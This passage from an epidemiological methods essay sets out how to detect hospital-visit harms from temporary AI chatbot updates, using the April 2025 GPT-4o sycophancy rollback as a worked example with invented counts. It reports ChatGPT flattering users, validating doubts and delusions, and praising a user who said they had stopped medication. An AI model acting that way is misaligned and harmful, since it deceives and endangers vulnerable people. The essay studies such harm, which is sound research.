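These shares may understate *p* for psychiatric admissions, because people with mental health problems use chatbots more. Among the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, 28 percent had asked a chatbot for advice about it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites studies in which 38 percent (Netherlands) and 49 percent (US) of adults with a past or present mental health condition had used AI for support. It also cites figures of 24 to 47 percent for adults in general, so some of the difference may come from how researchers recruited their samples.

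A value of 4 to 10 percent therefore seems reasonable for an update that affects emotional conversations. With 100 events a day, the update would have to multiply users' risk by 4 to 8.5 for the screen to have a good chance of detecting it.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis while using the chatbot:

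| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for messages also includes less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent of them was over a million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*).

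Many of these million people a week would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it for that reason, so the figure is not a count of people harmed. Suicidal thoughts are common. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 20 percent of US high school students had considered attempting suicide. To estimate harm, an analyst would need to know how many of the same users would have been in crisis without the chatbot, or with a different version of it. Also, most such conversations probably don't end in a hospital admission, and some may prevent one.

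OpenAI says its detection system has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 0.02 percent of users were truly psychotic or manic, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would flag 0.07 percent of users, and about five in seven of them would be false alarms. The company also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop, so a rise from one month to the next could come from a new definition. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

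The figures can't serve as *p* either. Suppose a third of adults use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.15 percent of those users show signs of suicidal planning. This group makes up 0.05 percent of adults, but if its members' risk of a self-harm admission is 100 times other people's, they account for about 5 percent of such admissions. An update that doubled their risk would give a population ratio of 1.05. According to the table of daily shocks, the screen would probably miss it even with 10,000 admissions a day.

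### What would make smaller harms visible

Once a category has about 1,000 events a day, adding exposed days helps more than adding patients. With shocks of 4 percent, ten times as many admissions would lower the smallest detectable ratio from 1.14 to 1.11. Combining four similar updates instead, each with its own control days, would lower it to 1.07, because the shocks on different dates partly cancel. This gain depends on the updates having similar effects. Armstrong and colleagues show that when true effects vary widely between cities, the precision of the average depends mainly on the number of cities. The same would apply to updates, so an average over four very different updates would be imprecise even with thousands of patients.

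A larger database helps most with rare diagnoses. Going from 10 to 100 events a day lowers the limit from 2.3 to 1.32, even with the shocks. Winquist, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Power estimation using simulations for air pollution time-series studies*, simulated emergency visits in Atlanta. With about 11 visits a day for irregular heart rhythms, four years of data gave only 31 percent power to detect a 2.6 percent increase. For a broader group of heart and circulatory diseases, tripling either the daily visits or the length of the study raised power from 29 to 70 percent. These gains don't fully carry over to an AI update, because additional years add no exposed days and the simulated counts had no shared daily shocks.

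Restricting the analysis to groups that use AI heavily raises *p* but discards events. Without daily shocks, doubling *p* is worthwhile if the group accounts for more than about a quarter of the events, because the standard error then less than doubles. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, one in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, about twice the share among all adults. Suppose that *p* is 10 percent in a category with 1,000 events a day, and 20 percent among young adults, who account for 300 of those events. With daily shocks of 4 percent, the smallest detectable ratio among users falls from 2.4 in the whole population to 2.0 in the young group.

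Medicare data worked well for studying air pollution, but they cover the age group in which a chatbot's effects would be most diluted. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 17 percent of people aged 65 or over use chatbots for health, compared with 44 percent of those aged 18 to 29.

Linked usage records would help more than any of this. In a category with 100 events a day and *p* at 10 percent, the records would identify the 10 daily events among users. Analysing only those events would lower the smallest detectable ratio among users from 4.0 to about 2.3, even with nine tenths of the data discarded. The analyst should define users by their activity before the stratum begins, so that illness during the stratum can't affect who counts as a user. Companies would have to supply the records. Parikh and colleagues call for mandatory data-sharing with privacy safeguards, and for registries of AI exposure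 modelled on those that track drug safety.

The analyst can also test fewer outcomes. With a single outcome chosen in advance, the multiplier falls from 4.52 to 2.8 standard errors and, if there are no daily shocks, the limit at 100 events a day falls from 1.30 to 1.18. But this gives up the main advantage of a screen, its ability to find harms nobody expected.

### What a null result excludes

Suppose hospitals record 408 admissions for self-poisoning on the four exposed days and 1,200 on the 12 control days. The rate ratio is 1.02. Allowing for daily shocks of 4 percent, the standard error is 0.062 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15. If the design's assumptions hold, the data are hard to reconcile with a rise in admissions of more than 15 percent across the whole population, or about 60 extra admissions over the four days.

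Among users, the same result rules out only much larger increases in risk. The upper limit of 1.15 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 among users if they account for 10 percent of the usual admissions, and to a ratio of 16 if they account for 1 percent. At 10 percent, the update could have doubled users' risk and put about 40 more people in hospital without contradicting the data.

The absence of a signal is weaker evidence than the interval. With 100 events a day, the screen flags a category only if its estimated ratio is at least 1.26. It would miss a true ratio of 1.10 about 98 percent of the time, and if it did flag one, the estimate would be much too high. Upper limits that hold for all 214 categories at once also require wider intervals, which for self-poisoning would run from 0.81 to 1.28.

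A ratio near 1 could also hide harm to some people and benefit to others. If the update caused 30 admissions and prevented 30 others, the total would not change. The counts would also exclude harm that appears after the stratum ends or never brings anyone to hospital. The analyst should therefore publish the interval for every category and the assumed value of *p*, not just report that the screen found no signals.

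## A worked example: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is probably the best candidate so far for a time-stratified study. It changed ChatGPT's default model, it lasted only a few days, and the company published an unusually full account of what went wrong.

According to that account, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks these changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT became more likely to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released the update.

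Other users soon objected. VentureBeat (2025) reprinted a test message whose writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the writer.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

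The analysis below is a design exercise. Its counts are invented, so its results are no evidence about whether the update harmed anyone.

### The protocol

The analyst should settle and publish each of these points before opening the health data.

The question is whether US emergency visits for any kind of illness or injury were more common while the 25 April version was in use than they would have been with the previous version.

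Daily counts could come from the National Syndromic Surveillance Program. CDC's *About NSSP* reports that 85 percent of US emergency departments send it data, often within 24 hours of a visit, and that the data include diagnosis codes and location. The analyst should use only departments that reported on every day of the study, because visits from a hospital that joined in late April would otherwise look like a rise in illness. Each state should have its own strata. *Space-Time-Stratified Case-Crossover Design in Environmental Epidemiology Study* includes an example that does this for each region of England and Wales. Because the exposed dates are the same in every state, separate strata don't change the national estimate, but they let the analyst drop a day in one state, for example after a tornado.

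The exposed days are Friday 25 to Monday 28 April. All users had the update for essentially the whole day only on the Saturday and Sunday, because the rollout was still finishing on Friday and the new system prompt was in place by Monday. A second analysis should therefore count only the weekend as exposed. Exposure on Tuesday 29 April is uncertain. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back overnight but that paying users would have to wait until later that day. The analyst should leave that Tuesday and Thursday 24 April out of both the exposed and unexposed days. This does not affect the main analysis, which uses only Fridays to Mondays.

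Six outcome categories seem worth naming in advance: psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts, self-harm, injuries from assaults, and seizures. Delusions and suicidal thoughts were among the most common harms in the Danish records that Aarhus University described. Assaults are included because the update fuelled anger. Seizures are included because ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), and stopping medication is dangerous for someone with epilepsy. Eating disorders were also common in the Danish records, but they rarely become an emergency within four days, so they belong with the 200 or so other categories in the wider screen.

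The main analysis counts visits on the exposed days. A second analysis covers the whole week from Friday 25 April to Thursday 1 May, to catch harm that took a few days to appear. The hour at which the rollback reached paying users hardly affects this second analysis. The analyst has to drop 24 April from the control Thursdays, because some users already had the update then.

The model is the conditional Poisson regression that Armstrong and colleagues recommend, with an adjustment for temperature. Four exposed days and a dozen control days are too few to show how much the counts normally vary from day to day, so the analyst should estimate that variation, and the effect of temperature, from earlier years at the same hospitals.

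The six named categories get a Bonferroni correction, so each needs a P value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The wider screen uses false discovery rate control.

The best placebo dates are in 2014 and 2019. The 2014 calendar was identical to 2025's, with Easter Sunday on 20 April, and in 2019 Easter fell one day later. The analyst can pretend that an update was in service from 25 to 28 April 2014 and from 26 to 29 April 2019, if enough of the hospitals were already reporting.

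### The calendar

The usual weekday-and-month strata give 12 control days, all before the update. Five-week strata, running from Friday 11 April to Thursday 15 May, put the exposed days in the middle and give 16 control days, eight on each side.

| Friday to Monday | Monthly strata | Five-week strata |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 April | Control | Not used |
| 11 to 14 April | Control | Control |
| 18 to 21 April (Easter) | Control | Control |
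| 25 to 28 April | Exposed | Exposed |
| 2 to 5 May | Not used | Control |
| 9 to 12 May | Not used | Control |

Matching on the day of the week matters here because half of the exposed days fell on a weekend. *Seasonal patterns in psychiatric emergency care visits* (Hernández-Calle and Bravo-Ortiz, 2021) reports an average of 7.5 psychiatric emergency visits a day on weekdays and 5.5 at weekends at one Madrid hospital in 2019. At those rates, comparing 25 to 28 April with all other days would give a rate ratio of 0.94 even if the update had no effect.

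Easter is a bigger problem, since four of the 12 control days in the monthly strata fall on Easter weekend. In *Who is afraid of Christmas?* (Schneider, Liwinski and colleagues, 2023), a study of the psychiatric clinics in Basel, emergency admissions were 21 percent lower on Good Friday, Easter Sunday and Easter Monday than on days outside the Easter and Christmas holidays. The ten years of records include only 30 Easter days, with about 120 admissions, so the true dip could be much smaller or larger. If admissions were 21 percent lower on all four days of the weekend and otherwise steady, a harmless update would have a rate ratio of 1.08.

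Easter can also push the estimate the other way. At two Berlin emergency departments, *Influence of Weekday and Seasonal Trends on Urgency and In-hospital Mortality* found a median of 303 visits on public holidays and 255 on other days, for all complaints combined. One likely reason is that doctors' practices are closed on holidays. For a category that follows the Berlin pattern, the four Easter days would raise the control average, and a harmless update would have a rate ratio of 0.94. The same screen could therefore make the update appear to increase mental health visits and reduce visits for ankle injuries.

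Neither city is a reliable guide to the United States, where Good Friday and Easter Monday are not federal holidays, so the dip in psychiatric visits may be limited to Easter Sunday. The placebo years are a better guide because they show the size of the Easter effect for each category in the hospitals under study.

### One category calculated three ways

Suppose the category is self-harm, and the update has no effect on it. Visits grow by 1 percent a week, which is plausible in April, since most of the whole-year studies that Schneider and colleagues reviewed found that suicides and suicide attempts peak in spring. Easter lowers visits by 20 percent on all four days. These are the invented counts:

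| Dates | Visits on each Friday and Monday | Visits on each Saturday and Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 April | 980 | 784 |
| 11 to 14 April | 990 | 792 |
| 18 to 21 April (Easter) | 800 | 640 |
| 25 to 28 April (update) | 1,010 | 808 |
| 2 to 5 May | 1,020 | 816 |
| 9 to 12 May | 1,030 | 824 |

All four weekdays follow the same pattern, so the Fridays alone give the estimate. With all the control days in April, it is 1,010 divided by the average of 980, 990 and 800, or 1.09. Without Easter, it is 1,010 divided by the average of 980 and 990, or 1.03. The table adds the five-week strata, with and without Easter. The intervals allow for daily shocks of 4 percent.

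| Control days | Number of control days | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly strata, all days | 12 | 1.09 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| Monthly strata without Easter | 8 | 1.03 | 0.96 to 1.09 |
| Five-week strata, all days | 16 | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.11 |
| Five-week strata without Easter | 12 | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

An analyst who used the standard strata without accounting for Easter would report about 310 extra self-harm visits in four days, all of them an artefact of the calendar. The P value would be about 0.003, low enough to remain significant after correction for six categories.

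Excluding Easter removes most of the error. The remaining 3 percent comes from the spring rise, because the control days left fall on average two and a half weeks before the exposed days. Excluding Easter slightly increases this part of the error, since it removes the nearest control days.

The five-week strata balance earlier control days with later ones, which removes the error caused by the trend. But they still include Easter, which now makes up a quarter of the control days instead of a third and produces a ratio of 1.05. Only the version that corrects for both the trend and Easter gives the right answer. Its control days still aren't perfectly balanced, because one earlier week and two later ones remain. The analyst could add 4 to 7 April to make up for the lost days, and the estimate would still round to 1.00.

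A quasi-Poisson model is no substitute for removing Easter. If the analyst fitted one to the monthly strata with Easter included, the dip would appear as overdispersion, about eight times the variation a Poisson model predicts. The estimate would stay at 1.09, but its interval would widen to 0.98–1.22, so neither this false signal nor a real harm of the same size would be significant.

The Easter effect is probably smaller in American data. If Easter Sunday were the only low day, the monthly strata with all their control days would give an estimate of 1.04, and about half of that error would come from the spring rise.

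Dropping the four Easter days doesn't correct for a rebound after the holiday. One study in Schneider and colleagues' review found that suicide attempts fell just before and during Christmas and rose straight after it, with a similar pattern at Easter. The update arrived four days after Easter Monday. If some people were still seeking care that weekend for problems they had put off over the holiday, counts on the exposed days would be too high whichever control days the analyst chose. The placebo years should show this too, because their pretend updates also start on the Friday after Easter.

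### What the centred strata cost

Carryover is the main drawback of control days after the withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the chatbot's effects lasted only a few hours for some users and weeks or months for others. Someone whose delusion began on 26 April might not reach an emergency department until 3 May, which counts as an unexposed day in the five-week strata.

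Suppose now that the update did raise self-harm visits by 10 percent, and that half of this excess remained after one week and a quarter after two. In the invented data without Easter, the five-week strata would give a ratio of 1.07, because the remaining excess raises visits on the later control days. The monthly strata would give 1.13 because they still include the spring rise. They have no carryover, since all their control days come before the update.

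The true value, 1.10, lies between the two estimates here, but an analyst can't count on that, because both would have been too low if visits had been falling through April instead. The two sets of strata have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to publish both estimates and to say in advance which is the main one. For a four-day update just after Easter, the five-week strata without the holiday weekend seem better, unless the analyst expects most of the harm to last for weeks.

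The later control days also include holidays. American data should be mostly unaffected, because Memorial Day fell on 26 May, after the strata end, though Mother's Day was on Sunday 11 May. In England, Monday 5 May was a bank holiday, and a 20 percent dip in visits that day would raise the estimate for a harmless update from 1.00 to 1.02. Much of Europe had a holiday on Thursday 1 May, and many people probably took the Friday off too. Press coverage of the withdrawn update could also have raised psychiatric visits in May.

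Other changes to ChatGPT are less of a concern than usual. OpenAI's release notes list an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, before the first control day, and then none until 25 April. OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April, between the second group of control days and Easter. On Monday 12 May, the last control day, it adjusted GPT-4o's instructions for making images, which is unlikely to have caused any hospital visits. On 14 May, after the last control day, GPT-4.1 mini became the fallback model for free users who reached their GPT-4o limit.

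### More flattery against less

ChatGPT was already flattering people on the control days. While the update was still in service, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, VentureBeat reported. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version, which staff called HH, with GG, another of those updates, from late March. The company didn't go back any further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

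The study would therefore compare HH with GG, that is, more flattery with less. Suppose that, compared with a chatbot that didn't flatter at all, GG raised visits for psychosis by 5 percent and HH raised them by 8 percent. The rate ratio would be 1.08/1.05, or about 1.03. The screen would very probably miss so small a difference. It would also miss the harm from GG itself, which would have been far greater in total because GG stayed in service for months.

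Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their account describes such conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, not just in four days of April. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport, and the company quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Because users could become this attached to GPT-4o, a null result for the update would not show that the model itself was safe.

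In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how a more sycophantic chatbot affects people's choices. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

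The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. More sycophancy weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the amount of flattery they are used to but react when there is more of it.

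If they are right, flattery should change people's decisions most when it increases suddenly, as it did on 25 April, which favours the case-crossover comparison. But someone choosing an investment in a short experiment is very different from someone who hasn't slept for three nights. The average effect was also modest, though a few people could have been severely affected.

The model may also have differed slightly between the control days before the update and those after it. OpenAI said it had restored the previous version, but it had also been changing the system prompt. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. If the restored model's replies were less flattering than before the update, the later control days would be a little safer than the earlier ones. The analyst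 can check for this by estimating the rate ratio separately with each group of control days, though carryover and the spring rise would also make the two estimates differ.

### Which results would justify follow-up

The results would deserve follow-up if, for example, visits for psychosis, mania and self-harm were each about 15 percent higher on the exposed days, in both sets of strata, after removing Easter. With about 900 visits a day, the analysis has a good chance of detecting a ratio of 1.11 or more in any of the six named categories. If ChatGPT users normally account for a tenth of the visits, a ratio of 1.11 means their risk roughly doubled.

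The details of the excess should also fit how the update reached people. The excess should be clear on the Saturday and Sunday, when everyone had the new version and OpenAI had not yet changed the prompt, and it should remain when any single day is removed. It should be larger among young adults, who use chatbots most, than among people over 65. It should appear in most states, because they all got the update at once. The same categories should have ratios near 1 in 2014 and 2019, and negative controls such as urgent cancer admissions should not change.

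An analyst should suspect a calendar effect if the excess disappears when the Easter days are excluded, or if the placebo years show a similar excess. A rise in dozens of unrelated categories would also be a sign of bias, especially if complaints of the Berlin kind seemed to become rarer at the same time.

A coincident event can be harder to recognise. On Monday 28 April 2025, the last exposed day, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over that day and the next two, an increase of 2.4 percent. A Spanish screen that allowed for a few days' delay might well attribute some of those deaths to ChatGPT.

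Their distribution suggests otherwise. Women aged 85 or over accounted for 98 of the 167, and few people that age are likely to have been asking a chatbot for advice. Portugal had the same update and the same blackout, but no clear excess. Spain showed little sign of extra deaths on the Monday and none over the preceding weekend. A power cut on the Monday would not have raised the count over the weekend, but a harmful update should have begun to do so.

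Daily counts would leave some patterns ambiguous. If only psychiatric visits began to rise on 29 April and stayed high into early May, the cause could be illness that had taken a few days to develop, or relatives who had read about the update and brought someone in. Both would affect the same diagnoses and much the same age groups.

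## How to check a signal and what to use when the design does not fit

Suppose a screen flags psychosis after a four-day update, with a rate ratio of 1.12. The analyst should start with checks that need only daily counts. Interviews and medical records can come last, because they cost the most and involve private information.

### Six checks, cheapest first

The easiest explanation to test is a data error. If one large hospital sent a day's records twice, its visits alone could produce much of the excess. The analyst can find such a hospital by recalculating the ratio with each hospital left out in turn. Diagnosis codes need checking too. US hospitals switch to a revised set of codes every 1 October, and GPT-6 began reaching users on 7 October 2026. A five-week stratum centred on its release would therefore span the change in codes as well as the change in model.

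Next, the analyst should use the placebo dates from the original screen to see how often a ratio of 1.12 occurs without an update. Plotting daily counts around the real release shows when the excess began. If visits were already high two days before the rollout, the update didn't start the rise.

The third check is to look at other regions. If an update reached every country at once, the excess should also appear in countries with different holidays and weather. If a product is limited to one country, the excess should appear only there. ChatGPT Health was still restricted to US users in November 2026, so a similar rise in Canadian emergency visits in late July would point to some other cause.

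The excess should also be larger in groups that use AI more. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people between 20 April and 27 May 2025, a period that includes the GPT-4o update. The last column of this table shows what would happen if an update tripled daily users' risk and affected nobody else, assuming that daily users normally have the same risk as other people their age:

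| Age | Share using AI daily | Expected rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 11.5% | 1.23 |
| 25 to 44 | 14.2% | 1.28 |
| 45 to 64 | 9.4% | 1.19 |
| 65 or over | 3.7% | 1.07 |

A calendar error would probably produce similar ratios at every age. The analyst can also compare urban and rural areas, since 14 percent of urban respondents used AI daily, compared with 7 percent of rural respondents. This check can't rule out publicity as an explanation, though, because news about chatbots matters most to the families of people who use them.

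The fifth check is to look for the same signal after a second temporary change of the same kind. The analyst now tests only psychosis, so does not need to correct for 214 categories. Suppose five of ten signals are real and five are due to chance. If each test has 80 percent power and a 2.5 percent chance of falsely finding harm, an average of about four real signals and 0.1 false ones would appear again. A bias that recurs every Easter would also appear again if both updates came just after Easter. A suitable second change may never come, and nobody should release a suspect model again just to test it.

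Finally, reviewers have to examine individual patient records. A ratio of 1.12 means that exposed days have 112 admissions for every 100 expected. Reviewers can't identify the 12 extra patients, but they can compare patients admitted on exposed days with those admitted on control days. If chatbot users normally account for 10 of every 100 admissions and all 12 extra patients are users, the share of users should rise from 10 percent on control days to about 20 percent on exposed days. Reviewers should not know which kind of day a record comes from. Staff must also have asked every patient about AI use, since otherwise the notes will mostly reflect which patients brought it up.

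### Designs for other kinds of change

Many AI changes don't suit a case-crossover study at all. Four other designs cover most of these cases:

| Situation | Design | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The change is lasting | Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued |
| Hospitals or regions get the change at different times | Difference-in-differences | Without the change, they would all have followed the same trend |
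| Records give the dates of each person's use | Self-controlled case series | The event doesn't alter later use or end the follow-up |
| People use the product for months or years | Target trial emulation | The analyst has measured every important difference between users and other people |

For an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to a long run of counts before the change, projects it forward and compares it with what happened. A simple version of the model is:

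log of the expected *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *g* × *t* + *b* × *x*(*t*) + *d* × *x*(*t*) × (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *t*₀ is the date of the change, and *x*(*t*) is 0 before it and 1 from then on. *g* is the old trend, *b* is any sudden jump, and *d* is any change in the slope. A real analysis would add terms for season and holidays. Suppose visits start at 100 a day and grow by 1 percent a week. After 20 weeks the projection is 122, so a count of 134 gives a rate ratio of 1.10. Unlike the case-crossover design, this method can detect harm that builds up over months, which would show up in *d*. But anything else that altered the trend at about the same time would also look like an effect of the AI change. A comparison group that hardly uses the product, such as people over 65, helps reveal these other causes.

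A difference-in-differences study uses such a comparison group from the start. Suppose deaths rise from 100 to 115 in hospitals that adopt a triage tool and from 100 to 108 in similar hospitals that don't. Dividing 1.15 by 1.08 gives a rate ratio of about 1.06. The comparison fails if hospitals adopted the tool because their emergency departments were already getting worse, so the analyst should check that the two groups followed the same trend before adoption.

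In a staggered rollout, the comparison hospitals should be ones that have not yet adopted the tool, because its effect may still be growing in those that have. Suppose hospital A adopts the tool in January and hospital B adopts it in April. The tool has raised deaths in A by 5 percent by March and by 15 percent by June, and it has raised deaths in B by 5 percent by June. Between March and June, deaths therefore rose by 5 percent in B and by 1.15/1.05, or about 10 percent, in A. An analyst who used A as the comparison for B would get a ratio of 0.96, and the harmful tool would appear to reduce deaths.

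The self-controlled case series, like the case-crossover design, uses only people who had the event. The analyst treats the dates of exposure as fixed and models when the event occurred, whereas in a case-crossover study the analyst treats the date of the event as fixed and models when exposure occurred. Growing use of a chatbot therefore doesn't bias a case series, although a trend in the illness can.

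Suppose 1,000 patients each have a year of chat logs showing use on 30 days. If 150 of their events fell on days of use and 850 on the other 335 days, the rates are 5.0 and 2.5 events a day, for a rate ratio of about 2. A hospital stay that prevents use would make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is, as it does with control days after the event.

Target trial emulation suits studies of long-term AI use. The analyst writes the protocol of an ideal randomised trial, including who could take part, what counts as treatment and when follow-up begins, and then imitates that trial with existing data. Since nobody assigned people to use AI at random, the analyst has to adjust for differences between the groups. An unmeasured difference, such as loneliness, could still distort the result.

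### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used this last design with three waves of a survey of US adults, from June 2024 to January 2025. It compared people who used generative AI several times a week or more with everyone else. The outcome was a later score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms that runs from 0 to 27. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so the study found no association between AI use and later depression.

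In a separate survey from spring 2025, Perlis and colleagues had found a link between AI use and depression. They estimated that daily users had 29 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than other people. But they measured use and symptoms at the same time, so depression might have led people to use AI more. In remarks quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers suggest that confounding may explain such earlier findings. They also say that the emulated trial can't rule out substantial effects in a very small group.

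The Danish record review, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, looked for such a group. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that of more than ten million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025, only 181 mentioned chatbots, and these concerned 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently before agreeing on the 38 patients. Eleven had worsening delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as understanding their symptoms.

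Both studies can be right, because a harm this rare would hardly change an average. The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the nearly 54,000 in the review. In the emulated trial, 3,109 of the 19,099 people returned for follow-up. If 15 percent of them were frequent users, as at the start, there were about 470 frequent users. At the Danish rate, the expected number harmed among them is 0.3, so the survey most likely included none. Even if the depression scores of 5 percent of frequent users had each risen by 10 points, the group's average would have risen by only 0.5 points, still within the interval.

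The two studies also measured different things. The PHQ-9 has no questions about delusions, and people who became seriously ill may have been less likely to answer a second survey. The emulated trial ended three months before the faulty GPT-4o update.

The Danish figure isn't a true rate of harm either. It covers only cases that staff wrote down, which is why Østergaard calls it "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's statement. But some of those patients might have got worse anyway, and the review has no comparison group to show how many.

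A larger American review also found few cases. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center identified 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013 percent. In the Danish review, the 11 patients with delusions were 0.02 percent of the total. The Vanderbilt preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that three raters read the notes and found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Counting notes that mention AI would not have separated these two groups.

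In 64 percent of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms. Most of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people at this stage turn to AI because they want an explanation for what is happening to them. If she is right, the illness leads to chatbot use, which then worsens the illness, so the chatbot's effect is very hard to isolate.

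Four of the 28 cases came in the 17 months before GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and 24 came in the 23 months after, so the monthly rate rose more than fourfold. The researchers suggest the model's sycophancy as an explanation. But this is an interrupted time series with only four cases before the release, too few to fit any trend. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing throughout.

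The small numbers may also explain why doctors' impressions differ. Vanderbilt's clinicians began their review after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected an influx of such patients after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, so a single psychiatrist could easily see none.

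### Østergaard's reports and the effect of publicity

Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions. In 2025 he described a sharp rise in reports of such cases since April and linked it to the GPT-4o update, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. Users and relatives wrote to him about their experiences. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) adds that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage surged.

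Publicity alone could produce a rise like this. Suppose 2,000 people a month develop delusions involving a chatbot, both before and after a newspaper story. If the story raises the share whose families write to a researcher from 0.5 to 5 percent, the letters increase from 10 to 100 a month. The jump in views also came at least a month after OpenAI withdrew the update, which fits the news coverage better than it fits the four days of exposure.

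The letters could still provide useful evidence if they include the date the illness began. Those dates should cluster in late April and early May if the update caused many of the cases, but spread over many months if publicity prompted people to write about older ones. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he calls his opinion uninteresting until someone tests it. He wants case reports, interviews with patients and experiments with volunteers.

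### What incident reports can add

Individual reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o because so many users complained online. Social media complaints mostly expose problems that people want to share, so a subtle error in insulin advice might never spread. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a permanent channel for reports about one named system, run by an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. The proposal is modelled on the US reporting system for vaccines.

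Reports can also show how a harm happened. A transcript may show that a chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine, which a count of emergency visits cannot show. An analyst could use such transcripts to choose outcome categories before the next screen.

Reports can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many people were exposed or what share of cases was reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish three possible causes of a rise in reports: a higher risk to each user, more users and a greater tendency to report. If the number of users grows by half and each case becomes four times as likely to be reported, reports rise sixfold with no change in the risk to each user.

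Self-driving cars are an exception. California makes companies that test them report collisions, and state records also show how many miles the cars drive, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate. For deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the software's popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reports also arrive late, with an average delay of 170 days in their data on self-driving cars, so a report is useless for studying a four-day update unless it gives the date of the event.

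News stories are an even more selective source. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the reports with enough detail, 57 percent concerned a death by suicide, and only one in 61 relied on police or medical documents. In the Danish records, by contrast, delusions were the most common problem.

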